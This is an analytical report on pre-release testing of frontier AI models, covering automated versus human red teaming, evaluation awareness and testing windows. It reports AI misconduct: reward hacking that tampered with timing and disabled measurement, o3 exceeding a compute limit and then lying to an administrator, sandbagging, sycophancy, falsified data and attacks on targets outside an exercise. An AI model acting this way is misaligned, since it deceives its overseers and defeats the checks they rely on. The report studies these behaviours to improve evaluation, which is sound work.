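The security company Dreadnode has more direct evidence on finding weaknesses. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 challenges on the company's platform. A typical challenge was to make a model reveal a secret. People who used automation at some point solved 69.5% of the challenges they tried, and people who worked only by hand solved 47.6%. But when people working by hand succeeded, they were often faster, particularly on challenges that called for creative reasoning.

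The figures probably overstate how much automation contributed. Someone who can write a program to attack a model may be more skilled or more persistent than the average user. In more than half of the "automated" cases, the user worked partly by hand. Mulla and colleagues also had to infer from the timing and content of the messages who was using automation.

The challenges also suited software unusually well, because each had a known goal and the platform could check automatically whether the user had reached it. A tester examining a new model often has neither a known goal nor an automatic check. Mulla and colleagues recommend that people develop the strategies and software test them thoroughly, which is close to how Meta said it divided the work for Llama 4.

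Cleaner comparisons between human and automated testers are hard to design. As *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out, human attackers range from experts to beginners, so an average over all of them may understate how well people can do. Software may need thousands more attempts than a person and still finish sooner, so counting successes per attempt can understate its effectiveness.

### Why repetition favours software

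The best argument for automation is that some dangerous behaviour is rare. If a model does something harmful in 1% of independent attempts, a tester needs about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The chance of not seeing it in 299 attempts is 0.99 to the power of 299, or just under 5%.

A person would need about 25 hours to make 300 attempts at five minutes each. Software can run the same attempts in parallel, perhaps overnight. For a behaviour that occurs once in a thousand attempts, the tester would need about 3,000 attempts, or six working weeks by hand. Rates this low are realistic. Mulla and colleagues found that only 0.03% of attempts succeeded on Dreadnode's hardest challenge.

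A small test can rule out little. OpenAI's main test for extremist propaganda had only 30 prompts, and o3 handled all of them acceptably. A model that failed on 9% of such prompts would still have about a 6% chance of a perfect score.

But the calculation assumes that the grader recognises the behaviour when it occurs. If it recognises only some cases, the tester needs more attempts:

| How often the behaviour occurs | Share of cases the grader recognises | Attempts needed for a 95% chance of detecting it |
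|---|---|---|
| 1% | All | 299 |
| 1% | Half | 598 |
| 1% | One in ten | 2,995 |
| 0.1% | All | 2,995 |
| 1% | None | No number is enough |

More computing power can make up for a mediocre grader, but not for one that doesn't check for the behaviour at all. A company whose software checks only for dangerous replies will not discover dishonest ones, however many tests it runs.

False alarms also take up people's time. If a grader wrongly flags 5% of harmless attempts, 300 attempts will produce about three real cases and 15 false alarms, and someone has to read all 18 transcripts to find the three. This is still much less work than reading 300, so automation can shorten a search considerably even when a person has to check the flagged transcripts.

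The attempts must also include situations in which the behaviour can occur. METR's tests of o3 provide a good example.

### Reward hacking in o3

According to the system card, METR found that o3 attempted reward hacking in about 1% of its runs on METR's tasks, but the rate varied widely between tasks. On a task that involved making software run faster, o3 tampered with the timing in 5 of 24 runs. At that rate, a tester would need 13 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the tampering at least once. A tester who chose tasks like this one would therefore need far fewer runs to find reward hacking than one who chose tasks where it is rare.

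METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a collection of software tasks. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and METR eventually found cheating in every run of one RE-Bench task. Cheating may have been more common on RE-Bench because the model could see the whole scoring program, which made it easier to exploit. In one run, o3 searched the scoring program's memory for the correct answer, returned it as its own work and disabled the part that would have measured the time properly.

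METR found these cases by combining software with human reading. The steps depended on the type of task:

1. For RE-Bench, it looked for suspiciously high scores and had people inspect those runs.
2. Where this turned up cheating, people read every run of the same kind of task. They found many more cases, because o3's attempts to cheat had often failed and so had not produced a high score.
3. For HCAST, where high scores were too common to be suspicious, METR had another model read the runs and report possible cheating. People then reviewed the reports.

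METR's two automated filters, an AI reader and a score filter, produced so many false alarms that METR used them only to choose what people should read. When METR compared them on a set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both caught the same two cases of cheating. The AI reader alone caught two more, and the score filter alone caught one other.

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. The same calculation here (four cases times three, divided by the two in common) suggests about six cases in total, including one that both filters missed. This estimate is rough because the numbers are so small, and it assumes that the filters miss cases independently. Subtle cheating would probably escape both, so the real number could be higher. METR thought it might have significantly underestimated the amount of reward hacking, though it also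 called its AI reader crude and expected that a much better one was feasible.

Later work supports that expectation for clear cases. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy. They then compared their own verdicts on cheating with those of several AI judges. On the 145 sound problems, the two best judges made no mistakes, and GPT-5 made one, a false alarm. On the nine faulty problems, whose tests rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions, GPT-5 made four mistakes, although nearly all were debatable.

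These results are encouraging but limited. The data contained only 12 cases of reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues mainly read solutions that at least one of their automated methods had flagged and spot-checked the rest, so a case that every method missed would probably not have counted as a mistake. OpenAI's rules for ordering deep dives have a similar weakness.

People were also better at noticing faults in the test itself. GPT-5 identified seven of the nine faulty problems in advance, and the researchers found the other two while reading the agents' work. OpenAI's coding agent wrote expected answers directly into its program on four of the nine faulty problems, compared with one of the 145 sound ones. If the researchers had not identified the faulty problems, they would have got a misleading picture of how often the agent cheats on ordinary work.

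### Automated review of a model's reasoning

Software can detect more when it can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote instructions for a model to look for reward hacking in o3's reasoning, and OpenAI ran that model on 2,752 of METR's past queries. OpenAI then gave METR the 15 most suspicious results and ten chosen at random from the rest. People at METR confirmed that the flagged reasoning was about cheating. This was good evidence that the flags were accurate, but ten of the remaining 2,737 results were too few to show how many cases the software had missed.

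METR used the approach more widely for GPT-5. It reported that AI review of the model's reasoning "detected many cases of the model cheating" and helped METR judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose. The first finding is more reliable because a person can check each case of cheating. The second also depended on OpenAI's answers about the model's training.

In separate experiments, METR gave models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. When a model had to reason in writing to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect that it had used the clue. This suggests that automated review works best for complicated plans, which is encouraging because many of the most worrying plans would be complicated.

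OpenAI added similar evidence to o3's system card in April 2026, a year after the model's release. Monitors that could read the model's reasoning judged its behaviour much more accurately than those that saw only its actions. The model was also bad at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to, with a success rate that fell towards 1% for long passages, so it probably could not easily have hidden a plan there. A newer model may be better at controlling its reasoning, so testers would have to measure this ability again before relying on monitors that read it.

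Reading a model's reasoning still cannot replace every human judgement. In another project that summer, METR found that an AI agent's code for a small set of real programming tasks often passed all the automated tests but "very rarely passed manual review". The tests checked whether the code worked, but the reviewers also considered whether it was good enough to use.

### Deception in o3

OpenAI's card lists no deception test of its own, so the evidence comes from Apollo Research. Apollo gave o3 goals, strongly encouraged it to pursue them, and watched whether it deceived people while doing so. In one scenario, o3 had 100 credits of computing time for an urgent job and instructions not to change the limit. It raised the limit to 500, then told an administrator it had stayed within the original amount. In another, it promised not to use a certain tool and used it anyway.

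The specialists at Apollo contributed mainly by deciding what to automate. They thought of situations in which deception would be useful to the model, and OpenAI had no comparable tests in the card. Apollo's scheming tests, on which o3 scored lower than o1, used at least 100 runs per model. That would have been slow to do by hand, so these findings do not show that people outperform software.

A single deception test would not have been enough. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* describes a later test in which o3 reported a false value in 0% of runs, or 1% when Apollo pushed it harder towards its goal. GPT-5 did so in 3% and 21% of runs, respectively. On this test alone, o3 would have seemed almost perfectly honest, but Apollo found it more deceptive than GPT-5 on average across its tests.

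Apollo considered it unlikely that o3 would cause a catastrophe through scheming. The tests put unusual pressure on the model, so they do not show how often it deceives ordinary users. A model may also behave better if it recognises that it is being tested, as evaluators later suspected of Claude Opus 4.6.

METR saw no sign of sandbagging in o3's outputs but, according to OpenAI's summary, warned that it would not necessarily be visible there. An expert reading the same outputs could have missed it as easily as an autograder. Access to the model's reasoning probably matters more for detecting sandbagging than whether the reviewer is a person or a program.

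### The GPT-4o update

Less than two weeks after the Financial Times report, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's automated tests, but some of its expert testers had doubts about it. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and doubts, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began the release on 24 April 2025, decided by the 27th that something was wrong, and started to withdraw the update the next day.

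OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that automated evaluations of a model update, including those of behaviour, "generally looked good". A small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", said that the model "felt" slightly off.

OpenAI wrote, however, that none of the expert testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. The release process also had no automated test for sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and had researchers working on related problems.

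OpenAI therefore chose good test results over a vague warning from human testers, which it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and user tests over the vibe checks. That is largely right, though the user tests also recorded human opinions. OpenAI said it launched because of the positive signals from users, and people may well prefer a flattering answer when they see only a few answers.

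Steven Adler, who once led OpenAI's testing for dangerous capabilities, wrote in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* (sjadler, 2025) that OpenAI "hadn't run the right tests" and definitely should have had some for sycophancy. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a harsher commentary, argued that OpenAI tests only for particular problems and not for worrying behaviour in general. It called for staff to think of other possible failures and write tests for them in advance.

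Adler's criticism is fair because sycophancy was a known risk and software could have checked for it cheaply. OpenAI promised to add a test that would catch the same problem next time, but the broader criticism would still apply to problems nobody has identified yet. OpenAI seemed to accept this, because it also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to block a release on qualitative evidence even when the metrics looked good.

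This case is good evidence that experts can notice things automated tests miss. It is weaker evidence for longer testing, because OpenAI already had the warning before the release. OpenAI needed someone to investigate what "slightly off" meant, or a rule that such a warning could delay the launch.

### Cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol

By June 2026, reward hacking had become frequent enough to invalidate a measurement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests. In another task, it extracted source code that described the expected answer. METR could identify these attempts, but its estimates of the model's time horizon still varied enormously depending on how it counted them.

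Excluding the runs with cheating did not solve the problem, because METR then had no data for several of its most informative long tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks were meant to take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. How METR treated a handful of runs could therefore change the result greatly.

More runs of the same tasks would have narrowed the statistical uncertainty, but people would still have had to decide how to count the cheating. Better tasks and clearer instructions, which both require expert work, might help. METR thought that the wording of its prompts could affect how often models cheat.

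METR found the obviousness of the cheating somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI's monitoring could catch it, it would probably catch more serious misbehaviour too. But METR warned that a future model with a cleaner record might only have learned to avoid detection. It said that ordinary pre-release testing could not rule this out, because evaluators would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Neither a larger automated test nor a few more outside expert testers would provide that access.

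### Which risks automation covers well

The evidence for automation is strongest for dangers that someone has already described and that software can recognise. The table gives a rough judgement of how far this holds for different risks.

| Risk | Coverage by automated tests | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Return of a known jailbreak | Good | Software can repeat old attacks on every version |
| Hacking ability | Good for success, weaker for failure | Software can verify a break-in, but a failed attempt may reflect poor elicitation |
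| Help with biological weapons | Adequate far below the danger level, poor near it | Tests saturate, and their scores are only proxies for what a novice could do |
| Reward hacking | Good if people read the flagged runs | AI judges recognise clear cases but struggle with ambiguous ones |
| Deception | Partial | Results vary greatly with the situations that testers think of |
| Deliberate underperformance | Poor | A convincing failure looks like a lack of ability |
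| Harmful behaviour that nobody has anticipated | Poor | No test or grader exists for it |

Expert testers are also unreliable at finding the behaviour in the last two rows. They may recognise that something is wrong without a test for it, as with GPT-4o, but they see far fewer conversations than software can produce. Rare and unfamiliar behaviour is therefore hard for both experts and automated tests to find. It probably works best to have software generate many varied situations and experts read the strangest results.

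For o3, automation was a good reason to spend less time on repeated checks of refusals, known jailbreaks and standard hacking challenges, but not to spend less expert time on biology or deception. OpenAI's own biology tests were close to the limit of what they could measure, and o3's system card lists no automated OpenAI test for deception.

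## Do evaluators find more when they have more time?

The best-known claim about testing time, made anonymously, is that some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities emerged only after two months of testing. A smaller case is better documented. METR had access to OpenAI's o1-preview from 3 to 9 September 2024, and at first the model did much worse on METR's tasks than GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released four months earlier. After METR's staff spent four days improving the scaffold, o1-preview performed about as well as the best public model METR had tested.

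### What four days changed for o1-preview

o1-preview was one of OpenAI's first reasoning models. METR had developed its tools on models that answer without long reasoning, which probably explains much of the poor start. If METR had stopped after the first runs, it would have reported that OpenAI's new model was weaker than its old one.

More runs with the same scaffold would have made the estimate more precise, but it would still have been wrong. The improvement came from people changing the setup and trying again.

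Four days were also too few for METR to finish evaluating o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini. It concluded that neither exceeded the best public model, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had produced a large gain, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. When scores are still rising as access ends, evaluators cannot tell how much another week would add.

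This case covers only one model and one team, so it does not show how much time evaluators usually need. There was also no comparison group, so four more days might have raised GPT-4o's score too, although METR had already had access to that model for months. The extra work corrected the measurement but did not uncover a new danger, and a developer has little reason to delay releasing a model that performs about as well as one already on sale.

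### METR's time with o3

METR made a similar complaint about o3 seven months later. It had tested the model in "a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds, and it expected more elicitation to produce higher scores, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. METR's estimate that o3 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half was therefore probably too low, but METR did not say by how much. Unlike with o1-preview, there is no before-and-after result to show how extra work would have changed the estimate.

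OpenAI came closest to a direct reply in its system card, published the same day as METR's results. Its summary of METR's work said that OpenAI had shared some internal test results and helped METR interpret its own results. It also included METR's view that accounting for "known elicitation gaps" might be important, but did not repeat the remark about the short time. OpenAI said more generally that week that its safety practices remained rigorous, which does not settle whether METR had enough time.

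Three different figures for o3's testing time are in circulation:

- OpenAI wrote that METR's work "spanned 15 days".
- METR wrote that it took "only three weeks", as quoted in miclchen's list of testing times.
- The Financial Times reported that some testers had less than a week.

The first two may describe the same period, since three working weeks contain 15 working days. Or METR may have counted preparation or writing that OpenAI left out. Either way, METR had to cover both o3 and o4-mini in that time.

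The third figure probably concerns other testers, since it cannot describe METR unless both published figures are wrong.

*Lab Behavior & Industry*, an online reference page, reports that the whole evaluation of o3 took less than a week, a reduction of more than 95% from GPT-4. The same calculation with METR's 15 days gives about 92%. Both reductions are large, but neither percentage compares the same testers doing the same work.

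### Testing times from 2023 to 2026

The table below shows how long before release each tester first had the model and, separately, how long the tester worked on it. Reports by OpenAI and METR confirm the figures for o1-preview, GPT-4.5, o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The last row comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The rows for the Claude models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.5, and the date METR first had GPT-5, are less certain because they come from miclchen's quotations from system cards and evaluators' reports.

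| Model and release | Outside tester | First access before release | Time spent testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Individual experts | Not stated (recruiting began about 7 months before) | Not stated |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Individual red teamers | About 2.5 months | Not stated |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 9 days | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | At most 7 days, on an earlier checkpoint |
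| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Not stated | Mostly a single week |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | Not stated | 15 days or three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 4 weeks | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 7 days | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 15 days | About two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | At least 11 days | 8 days |
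| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Not stated | 3 working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | 12 days | Not stated, but shorter |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Not stated | 8 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo Research | Not stated | 3 days |

METR's rows for OpenAI's models are the easiest to compare because the same organisation did similar work each time. Its testing time rose from about a week for o1-preview and GPT-4.5 to two or three weeks for o3 and three for GPT-5, then fell to about two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR had at least twice as long with o3 as with GPT-4.5 two months earlier. Testing time therefore did not fall steadily for every tester. This is consistent with the Financial Times report, which covered other testers and made a comparison with GPT-4.

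The British institute's time with Anthropic's models, by contrast, fell from eight days for Claude Opus 4.5 to three working days for Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. The American government's testers, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had about a week with each model. For Opus 4.5, that week included at least two or three days of red teaming.

Since late 2024, the disclosed times have mostly ranged from three days to three weeks. Only the two oldest models have times in months, and in those cases experts tested a series of versions while OpenAI was still changing the models. METR's four weeks with GPT-5 is the only recent period that reaches the 20 business days that a European code of practice recommends, and it is unclear whether METR kept its access until the release.

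The record is also incomplete because companies tested many models without publishing how long the testing took, and they may be more willing to publish long durations. The week of testing listed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet may include some work done after release, since METR published its results in April 2025, more than a month after the model came out.

### Days of access and days of testing

METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming, shows how much of a two-week window can go on waiting and repetition. METR published these dates, all in November 2025:

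- **4 November:** METR received an early checkpoint.
- **5 November:** It gained access to the model's written reasoning and sent OpenAI its questions about the model's training.
- **7 November:** It received a second checkpoint.
- **10 November:** OpenAI answered the most important questions.
- **11 November:** OpenAI told METR that the second checkpoint was the final one.
- **12 November:** OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
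- **14 November:** METR sent OpenAI a draft of its report.
- **19 November:** OpenAI released the model, and METR published its results.

METR collected all the results in its report after the warning of 12 November, except those on the early checkpoint. It therefore had two days before the draft and a week before the release, although the window was 15 days long.

The first week was still useful. METR read the early checkpoint's failed runs to check for faulty tasks and found seven. It could also repeat its main tests quickly because they were automated. An expert who had spent the first week talking to the model could not have repeated that work in two days. Automation made this window more productive, but a bug on 17 November instead of the 12th would have left METR with almost nothing to report.

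Late changes are an even bigger problem for tests of safeguards. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for the safeguards on GPT-5.5's hacking abilities in six hours of expert red teaming. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its outside red teamers had confirmed the final safeguards blocked every serious jailbreak they had verified. But the institute could not properly test the final version.

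Six hours were enough to prove that the safeguards had a flaw, but six hours without finding one would have been weak evidence that the repair worked. In his article, Shakeel Hashim concluded that the public had only OpenAI's word that it did, while accepting that the model might be perfectly safe. A long testing window gives little protection if the developer replaces the safeguards on the last day, so protection depends on how many days remain after the last important change.

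### Apollo Research and Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research reached no conclusion about Claude Opus 4.6 and gave the time it would need as one reason. Anthropic gave Apollo a first checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second two days later, then released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest.

Apollo's tests for deception and sabotage work only if the model behaves as it would in real use. Opus 4.6 showed so much awareness of being tested that Apollo did not think its results would reveal much about the model's true behaviour without new experiments. According to the system card passage that miclchen quotes, Apollo expected developing these to take "a significant amount of time" and decided "to not provide any formal assessment" at that stage.

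Anthropic released the model without one. It had other evidence, including its own alignment assessment, but that assessment ran into the same difficulty. By Anthropic's measure, Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test less often than Opus 4.5 had. But other analysis, by Anthropic and by outsiders, suggested that the model could often tell a test from real use without mentioning it, so the lower number was little reassurance.

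Apollo's case is a stronger argument for longer testing windows than METR's complaint about o3, because METR had a result it expected to be somewhat too low, whereas Apollo had nothing it was willing to present as an assessment. It is less clear how much longer Apollo would have needed, since "a significant amount of time" could mean three weeks or three months. Nobody had a reliable way to stop a capable model from recognising a test, so a company that promised to wait for Apollo might have had to wait for a research breakthrough.

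The decision also depended on Apollo's standards. Another evaluator might have published the scores with a warning. That would have added a page of results to the system card, but readers could easily have found a low rate of deception reassuring despite the warning.

### How evaluation awareness makes testing slower

Suppose a model behaves honestly in all but a few of 1,000 test conversations, and in 500 of them it writes that it is probably being tested. Staff can discard those 500 and run 1,000 more to replace them, which takes some computing but hardly any of their time.

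The model may also have had the same suspicion in the other 500 without writing it down, which is a harder problem. To find out whether suspicion affects its behaviour, evaluators have to identify what makes the test recognisable, such as an email that is too convenient or a company with no history, then build a more realistic version, run both and compare the results. If the model behaves worse in the realistic version, the original score overstated how well it behaves. If it behaves the same, evaluators still have to consider whether the new version was realistic enough to avoid suspicion.

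Each round of testing takes human thought as well as computing. Evaluators can prepare some of the material in advance, but they cannot know which signs of testing a new model will detect until they have access to it. Evaluation awareness therefore adds to the work they must do during the pre-release testing period.

Apollo's tests of GPT-6 Astra show what automated testing can and cannot do in a short time. Apollo had three days, with fast access to the model's written reasoning on two of them. In one test, which simulated research on the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo also ran 20,000 control runs in which the prompt described the harm that false data would do, and Astra did not falsify data in any of them.

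No team could have done this by hand in three days, and the large number of runs mattered. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, had falsified data in 36 of 100 runs of the same test. If Apollo had run the test on Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

But the speed did not help Apollo interpret its results. In 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting, Astra mentioned that it might be in a test, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5. At the highest setting, Astra's rate was 51%. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo believed that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Apollo had reached a similar conclusion about Opus 4.6 seven months earlier, though this time it published its results.

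The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with the same model. It simulated difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and tested whether Astra would attack targets outside the exercise. Some of its attacks involved inserting malicious code into software that other people use. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more clearly.

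Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. The result would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only after correctly concluding that the environment was simulated. The institute did not yet know whether this was the case and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the system card. In separate work on how easily people can monitor Astra, the institute reported that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It also could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent.

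OpenAI has found a way to reduce evaluation awareness, at least in tests run by its own staff. It took 54,218 programming tasks that employees had previously given its models, recreated the circumstances and had Astra take the next turn. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of these tasks, far below Apollo's figures, though the two used different methods. Astra also received 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference was about 57% when OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model showed awareness, so the awareness that the models expressed did not explain the improvement.

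Tests built from real work can run automatically on each new model, so this approach could save time and improve realism. But outside evaluators do not have OpenAI's records, and ordinary office tasks rarely give a model a strong reason to deceive anyone. Apollo builds artificial scenarios because the situations they simulate are rare in the records.

### Whether better-prepared evaluators need fewer days

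Developers could reasonably answer that a team with good tools can do in two days what used to take two weeks, and METR's work provides some support for this. In June 2025, METR tested several models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen using Triframe, a scaffold it already had. It spent roughly one workday on elicitation for each model, less than for some earlier models.

METR had no launch date to meet for this evaluation. The models were already public, and METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists the evaluation as having had no company involvement. METR itself chose to spend one workday on it, so staff time can limit an evaluation even when the testing window does not. But METR also warned that another scaffold might bring out the models' abilities much more effectively, the same reservation it had about o3.

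GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is better evidence for the developers, because METR checked whether its usual methods had missed much. METR's main estimate of the model's time horizon was about 2 hours and 42 minutes. It then tried several changes:

| Change | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Count reward hacking as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Make both changes | About 5 hours 15 minutes |
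| Use OpenAI's own Codex scaffold | Less than an hour, on a somewhat different set of tasks |

All but the last of these fall within the range METR already considered plausible, from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR also allowed the model 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget so far, but saw only modest gains beyond 5 million. It concluded that none of the changes would alter its view of the risk.

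These checks increased confidence and found no new ability, as a developer would hope from a mature set of tests. They were also incomplete. METR could not run the alternative scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as its own scaffolds, and it looked for signs of deliberate underperformance in only 81 transcripts. It chose not to assess whether the model might sabotage OpenAI's work, partly because a convincing answer might require much closer cooperation with the company.

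METR had a few days with nearly final versions of both o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A few days of work on the scaffold changed o1-preview's result substantially, but similar effort 14 months later hardly changed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. The most likely explanation is that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was a small step beyond GPT-5, and METR had by then spent a year adapting its tools to reasoning models. o1-preview was a new kind of model, and it looked weak partly because the tools had been designed for its predecessors.

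Preparation therefore saves the most time when a new model closely resembles the last one. It saves less when the model works differently, recognises the tests or cheats on them in new ways, and evaluators may not know whether it does until they have started testing. A fixed window of a few days suits a model much like its predecessor. It would be more sensible to start with a short window and extend it if scores were still rising, many failures looked fixable or the model kept identifying the tests.

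Developers can also do some of the preparation for evaluators. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR a setup guide for its Codex software, access to the model's unedited reasoning, a second version of the model that METR called "railfree", and updated answers to an earlier questionnaire. An evaluator who has to ask for each of these after the testing period begins could lose several days.

Early access to a related model can also help. METR received o1-mini six days before o1-preview, so it could see how OpenAI's reasoning models behaved before the larger one arrived. A developer training a family of models can give evaluators this kind of head start without delaying the release.

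## Who should decide how long testing lasts?

Developers decide how long outside evaluators can test an unreleased model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets no minimum, and evaluators usually work under a contract with the company they are testing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) predicts the same arrangement for evaluators who work inside a developer. An evaluator that thinks a week is too short cannot make the company wait, but it can ask for longer, publish a warning or decline to give an assessment, as Apollo Research did with Claude Opus 4.6.

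The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, wrote that third-party assessments may help build confidence in safety claims "in appropriate contexts", which leaves its members a lot of discretion. But since July 2025, a European code of practice and a standard written by evaluators have both given a figure of 20 business days.

### The European code's 20 business days

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes one way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Appendix 3.4 of its safety chapter, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, requires that testing teams have enough time to design or adapt their evaluations, fix faults in them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. As an example, the Code lists at least 20 business days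 as appropriate for most risks and methods.

The European figure of 20 business days is about 28 calendar days. METR first got access to GPT-5 exactly 28 days before its release, though it shared preliminary results after 22 days. It had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for 15 days, about half the European figure. The UK AI Security Institute had Claude Opus 4.6 for three working days, or 15% of that figure.

These comparisons are approximate because the code counts working time, including time to design tests, rather than the days between first access and release. A team could do some of that work before it receives the final model. The words "for example" and "most" also make the figure a guide rather than a strict minimum. A developer could argue that a week was enough because its mature tests needed no new design work. OpenAI made a similar argument in April 2025.

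The code gives quick automated tests a limited role. Companies that sign it run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated ones, at set points while a model is in development. These evaluations do not have to meet the standards in Appendix 3, but a worrying result can lead to a fuller assessment.

The company must do a full assessment before release in any case. Software can run much of it, but testers must draw out the model's capabilities at least as well as likely misusers could, and outside evaluators must normally take part. Under OpenAI's framework, by contrast, the Safety Advisory Group can recommend no further action based on low automated scores alone.

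### Exceptions to outside testing

A company can skip outside evaluation for a given risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. The company must foresee no materially different way the new model could cause harm and know of no difference that would materially raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher than the old one on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.

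This exception suits a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model. It fits OpenAI's 2025 argument less well, because OpenAI wanted faster tests for models that kept getting better. The older model must also have completed the full assessment or been on the market before the code came out. A company therefore cannot compare each new model with the last exempted one and let many small increases add up.

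The other exception applies when a company looks for qualified evaluators and finds none. The company has to start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days. It also has to account for the missing evidence when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it opened the call only after finishing the model, the call and a 20-day evaluation would together take eight weeks. It can avoid most of that delay by searching while the model is still in training.

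OpenAI's framework also allows for a shortage of evaluators, but the code makes the company search first.

### Whom the code binds and who enforces it

Signing the code is voluntary. Its safety chapter is for the most advanced models on the EU market, and the chapter's chairs gave o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples. They assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta declined. Companies that don't sign must still meet the AI Act's duties, but they can show that they do in other ways. The code came out three months after o3, so OpenAI could not have broken it when testing that model.

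The European Commission enforces the Act through its AI Office. Under the Act's timetable, it could fine developers of general-purpose models from 2 August 2026, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before fining a company over a short testing period, the Commission would have to conclude that the company had failed in its duties under the Act. The company could argue that its testing time was appropriate for the risk and the method.

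The Commission has also been preparing to test models itself. In April, the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, commented on the Commission's draft rules, under which its evaluators could get model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Such access could expose poor testing, but probably not in time to delay a release. Staffing may also limit enforcement. When the code came out, its chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people.

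### The evaluators' standard

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluators. Speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and other organisations took part in its launch, according to Transluce's event page, *AI Evaluator Forum*. Its standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main ones as sufficient model access, computing power and time, and control over the methods and the presentation of results.

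AEF-1 states that at least 20 business days "are often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", as miclchen quotes it. This is narrower than the European provision, which covers most risks and methods whether or not the model is novel. The focus on novel systems matches METR's experience with o1-preview and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the more novel of which was harder to test quickly.

The standard applies to the evaluators who adopt it and does not oblige a developer to give them more time. It mainly affects what they disclose. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, promises to report how long it had access to a model and, if that was too short, how the lack of time probably affected its judgement of the risk. Developers cannot remove unfavourable findings from its reports.

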